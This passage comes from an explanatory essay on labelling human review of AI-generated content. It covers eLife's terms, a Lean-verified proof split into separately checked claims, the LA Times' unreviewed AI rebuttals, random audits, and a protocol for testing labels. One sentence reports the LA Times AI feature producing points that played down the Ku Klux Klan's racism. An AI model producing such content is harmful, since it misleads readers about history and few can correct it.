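The test was strict, since swapping two neighbouring words counted as getting the order wrong. Even so, editors had chosen eLife's words to form a scale, and most readers, though highly educated, could not put them in order. Participants also differed more in how they interpreted eLife's words. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that showing readers the whole scale might help, but they did not test this.

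An industry that wanted standard review labels could print the same short checklist on every article, for example "Facts compared with sources: yes. Advice assessed by a specialist: no." Readers would then see which checks were done and which weren't. Numbered labels such as "Level 2 of 4" would also avoid invented names, but they would be less clear. A higher level wouldn't necessarily include the checks below it, since an expert's judgement doesn't include a fact-check.

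### A check with an exact scope

Mathematicians have recently shown how exact a statement about checking can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library and their colleagues certified that it was correct. They divided this into four claims:

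| Claim | How they checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory examined it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent tools compared the statements |
| The proof is valid | Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted it |

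Only the first claim depends mainly on human judgement. It concerns a short statement, not the 17 million lines of code, and the experts had vetted that statement for Lean's library. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's own checker went through all 175,187 modules of the code and rejected none. On the evening of the release, he listed the result and details of each check, named two that were still running, and disclosed that he had used an AI tool to run the checks. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat them.

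The certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but not that anyone understands it. The communities expect other mathematicians to help explain the proof's new ideas.

A clinic can't copy this, because nobody can write a formal definition of good medical advice. It can still divide a review into separate claims, describe how it checked each one and list any unfinished checks. It can also automate some checks. A program could have recalculated the compound interest in CNET's explainer, leaving the editor more time to judge the advice.

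### Disclosing that nobody checked

At the other extreme, a publisher can disclose that nobody reviewed the content. In 2025 the Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, an AI feature that immediately rebuts the newspaper's opinion articles (Walfisz, 2025). Its notice stated that the AI content "is not reviewed by journalists before it is published".

The notice is clear that none of the rebuttals are reviewed, so readers should trust them no more than any other unreviewed AI text. PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* quotes a different wording, which says that editorial staff do not "create or edit" the content. That is less clear, because an editor could read and approve a text without editing it.

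Trusting News commends the newspaper's openness but warns that removing human oversight can make the public sceptical. If the rebuttals contain more errors than the rest of the newspaper, an honest notice should make the public sceptical.

Publishing AI output without a review can be unwise even if the publisher is honest about it. Soon after the launch, the newspaper removed the AI's points from a column about the Ku Klux Klan after critics objected that the points played down the Klan's racism. The notice had warned readers, but few could have corrected the history themselves.

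LAist, a public radio newsroom in the same city, promises the opposite. Under its policy, journalists treat anything from an AI tool as unverified and confirm the facts through their own reporting and trusted sources, and whoever reviewed the work is accountable for it. The policy describes the checking well, but a reader can't tell whether the journalist followed it for a particular article.

### Long notices go unread

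Most people don't read long notices. When Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network, 74% skipped its privacy policy and 98% missed a clause in its terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

A layered notice is a partial solution. Everyone sees a short line like the one from Dr Patel's clinic, and those who want more can open the full version. But an organisation could put the reassurance in the first layer and the limits in the second. If 5% of patients open the second layer, 95% will never learn that Dr Patel didn't read the hospital letters. The short line should therefore include the most important thing the reviewer did not check, even if this means leaving out the reviewer's qualifications.

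### Honest publishers may lose trust

A publisher that admits gaps in its reviews may lose readers to one that writes only "reviewed by our experts". In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, fewer readers were willing to subscribe after reading a detailed notice, though the evidence for this was weak.

Disclosure does not always reduce trust. Nielsen Norman Group describes a review of 47 studies by Licenji and Hoxha, who found no consistent reaction to AI in news. Only ten of the studies isolated the effect of telling readers that AI was used, and these found no consistent loss of trust either. But these ten studies concerned AI labels, and an admission such as "nobody checked the figures" could well do more harm.

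Some of the loss would also be deserved, but it would be unfair for an honest publisher to lose out to a rival whose reviews are no better. A common standard could prevent this by requiring both publishers to fill in the same checklist, making a blank entry on the rival's articles as visible as the honest publisher's admission. The standard would need enforcement, since most kernel contributors seem to have ignored even a one-line tag. It would also need testing, or the industry might adopt terms that readers misunderstand, as eLife did.

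### Publishers can game the numbers

If readers reward a high detection rate, publishers will look for easy ways to raise it. A publisher whose reviewers catch 37% of real errors might be able to report 90% by planting only obvious errors in its tests. It could also test only its best reviewers, or warn reviewers in advance.

Random audits of published work are harder to manipulate. An outside auditor picks outputs after the publisher has released them and checks them without knowing who reviewed each one. Suppose a publisher claims that 5% of its reviewed articles contain a material error, when the true figure is 13.4%. In a random sample of 60, the auditor should expect to find about eight faulty articles instead of three. There is only about a 3% chance that the sample would contain three or fewer and so appear to support the publisher's claim.

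Audits have weaknesses too. Auditors miss some errors, so the reported error rate will usually be too low. A publisher that pays for its own audit can also look for a lenient auditor. A common standard could specify who draws the sample and what counts as a material error. Without such rules, two publishers' error rates are hard to compare.

### Precise claims create liability

Lawyers may prefer "reviewed by a doctor" because it is hard to prove false. A specific claim, such as that Dr Patel opened the August kidney test, can probably be checked against the clinic's software records.

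Vague wording is risky because, in advertising, the Federal Trade Commission holds companies to the impression a claim gives. A precise statement limits what the organisation promises, much as the terms of "Reviewed-by" state that the reviewer does not guarantee the patch works.

Admitting that Dr Patel didn't open the old hospital letters is more awkward. If one of them mentions a stomach ulcer, the patient's lawyer could quote the admission against the clinic. The lawyer might discover the omission anyway, and the admission gives the patient a chance to mention the ulcer first. But it doesn't excuse the clinic if a careful doctor would have opened the letters. In that case Dr Patel should open them, and having to write down what it skips may help the clinic notice this sooner.

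### Testing a label before release

An organisation can find out how people understand a label before using it:

1. **Measure the error rate.** Use blinded checks on a random sample of reviewed outputs to get a benchmark for readers' trust.
2. **Write several versions.** Compare the current label with at least two alternatives, including one that names an important omission. Keep the text and any mention of AI the same in every version.
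3. **Test comprehension.** Ask people from the intended audience what the reviewer did and didn't do, for example whether Dr Patel read the hospital letters. European guidance on medicine leaflets offers a benchmark. At least 90% of people should be able to find a piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it.
4. **Ask for a number.** Have readers estimate how many of 100 replies with the label contain an error that matters. Compare each person's answer with the measured rate, because an average can hide large mistakes. If half of the readers think that 73% of the replies are correct and the other half think that all of them are, the average is almost exactly 86.6%, but nobody is close to it.
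5. **Observe what people do.** Randomly assign readers to the versions, and give them both correct and wrong replies. Record which ones they accept and what they look up. If each person judges one wrong reply, the test needs about 385 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%.
6. **Test later checkers separately.** Plant errors both in the parts that the label describes as checked and in the rest. A good label should shift their effort towards the unchecked parts without making them miss many more errors elsewhere.
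7. **Set the rules for choosing in advance.** Reject any label that makes readers accept more wrong replies without helping them tell right from wrong. Among the others, choose the one that brings readers' estimates closest to the measured rate, even if another label scores higher on trust.

A single clinic could run the comprehension test with 20 patients but would struggle to recruit several hundred people for the fifth step. A professional body could run that step once for a shared label, and each clinic could measure its own error rate. Clinics would have to repeat that measurement whenever they changed the AI tool or gave their doctors more drafts to review in the same hours.
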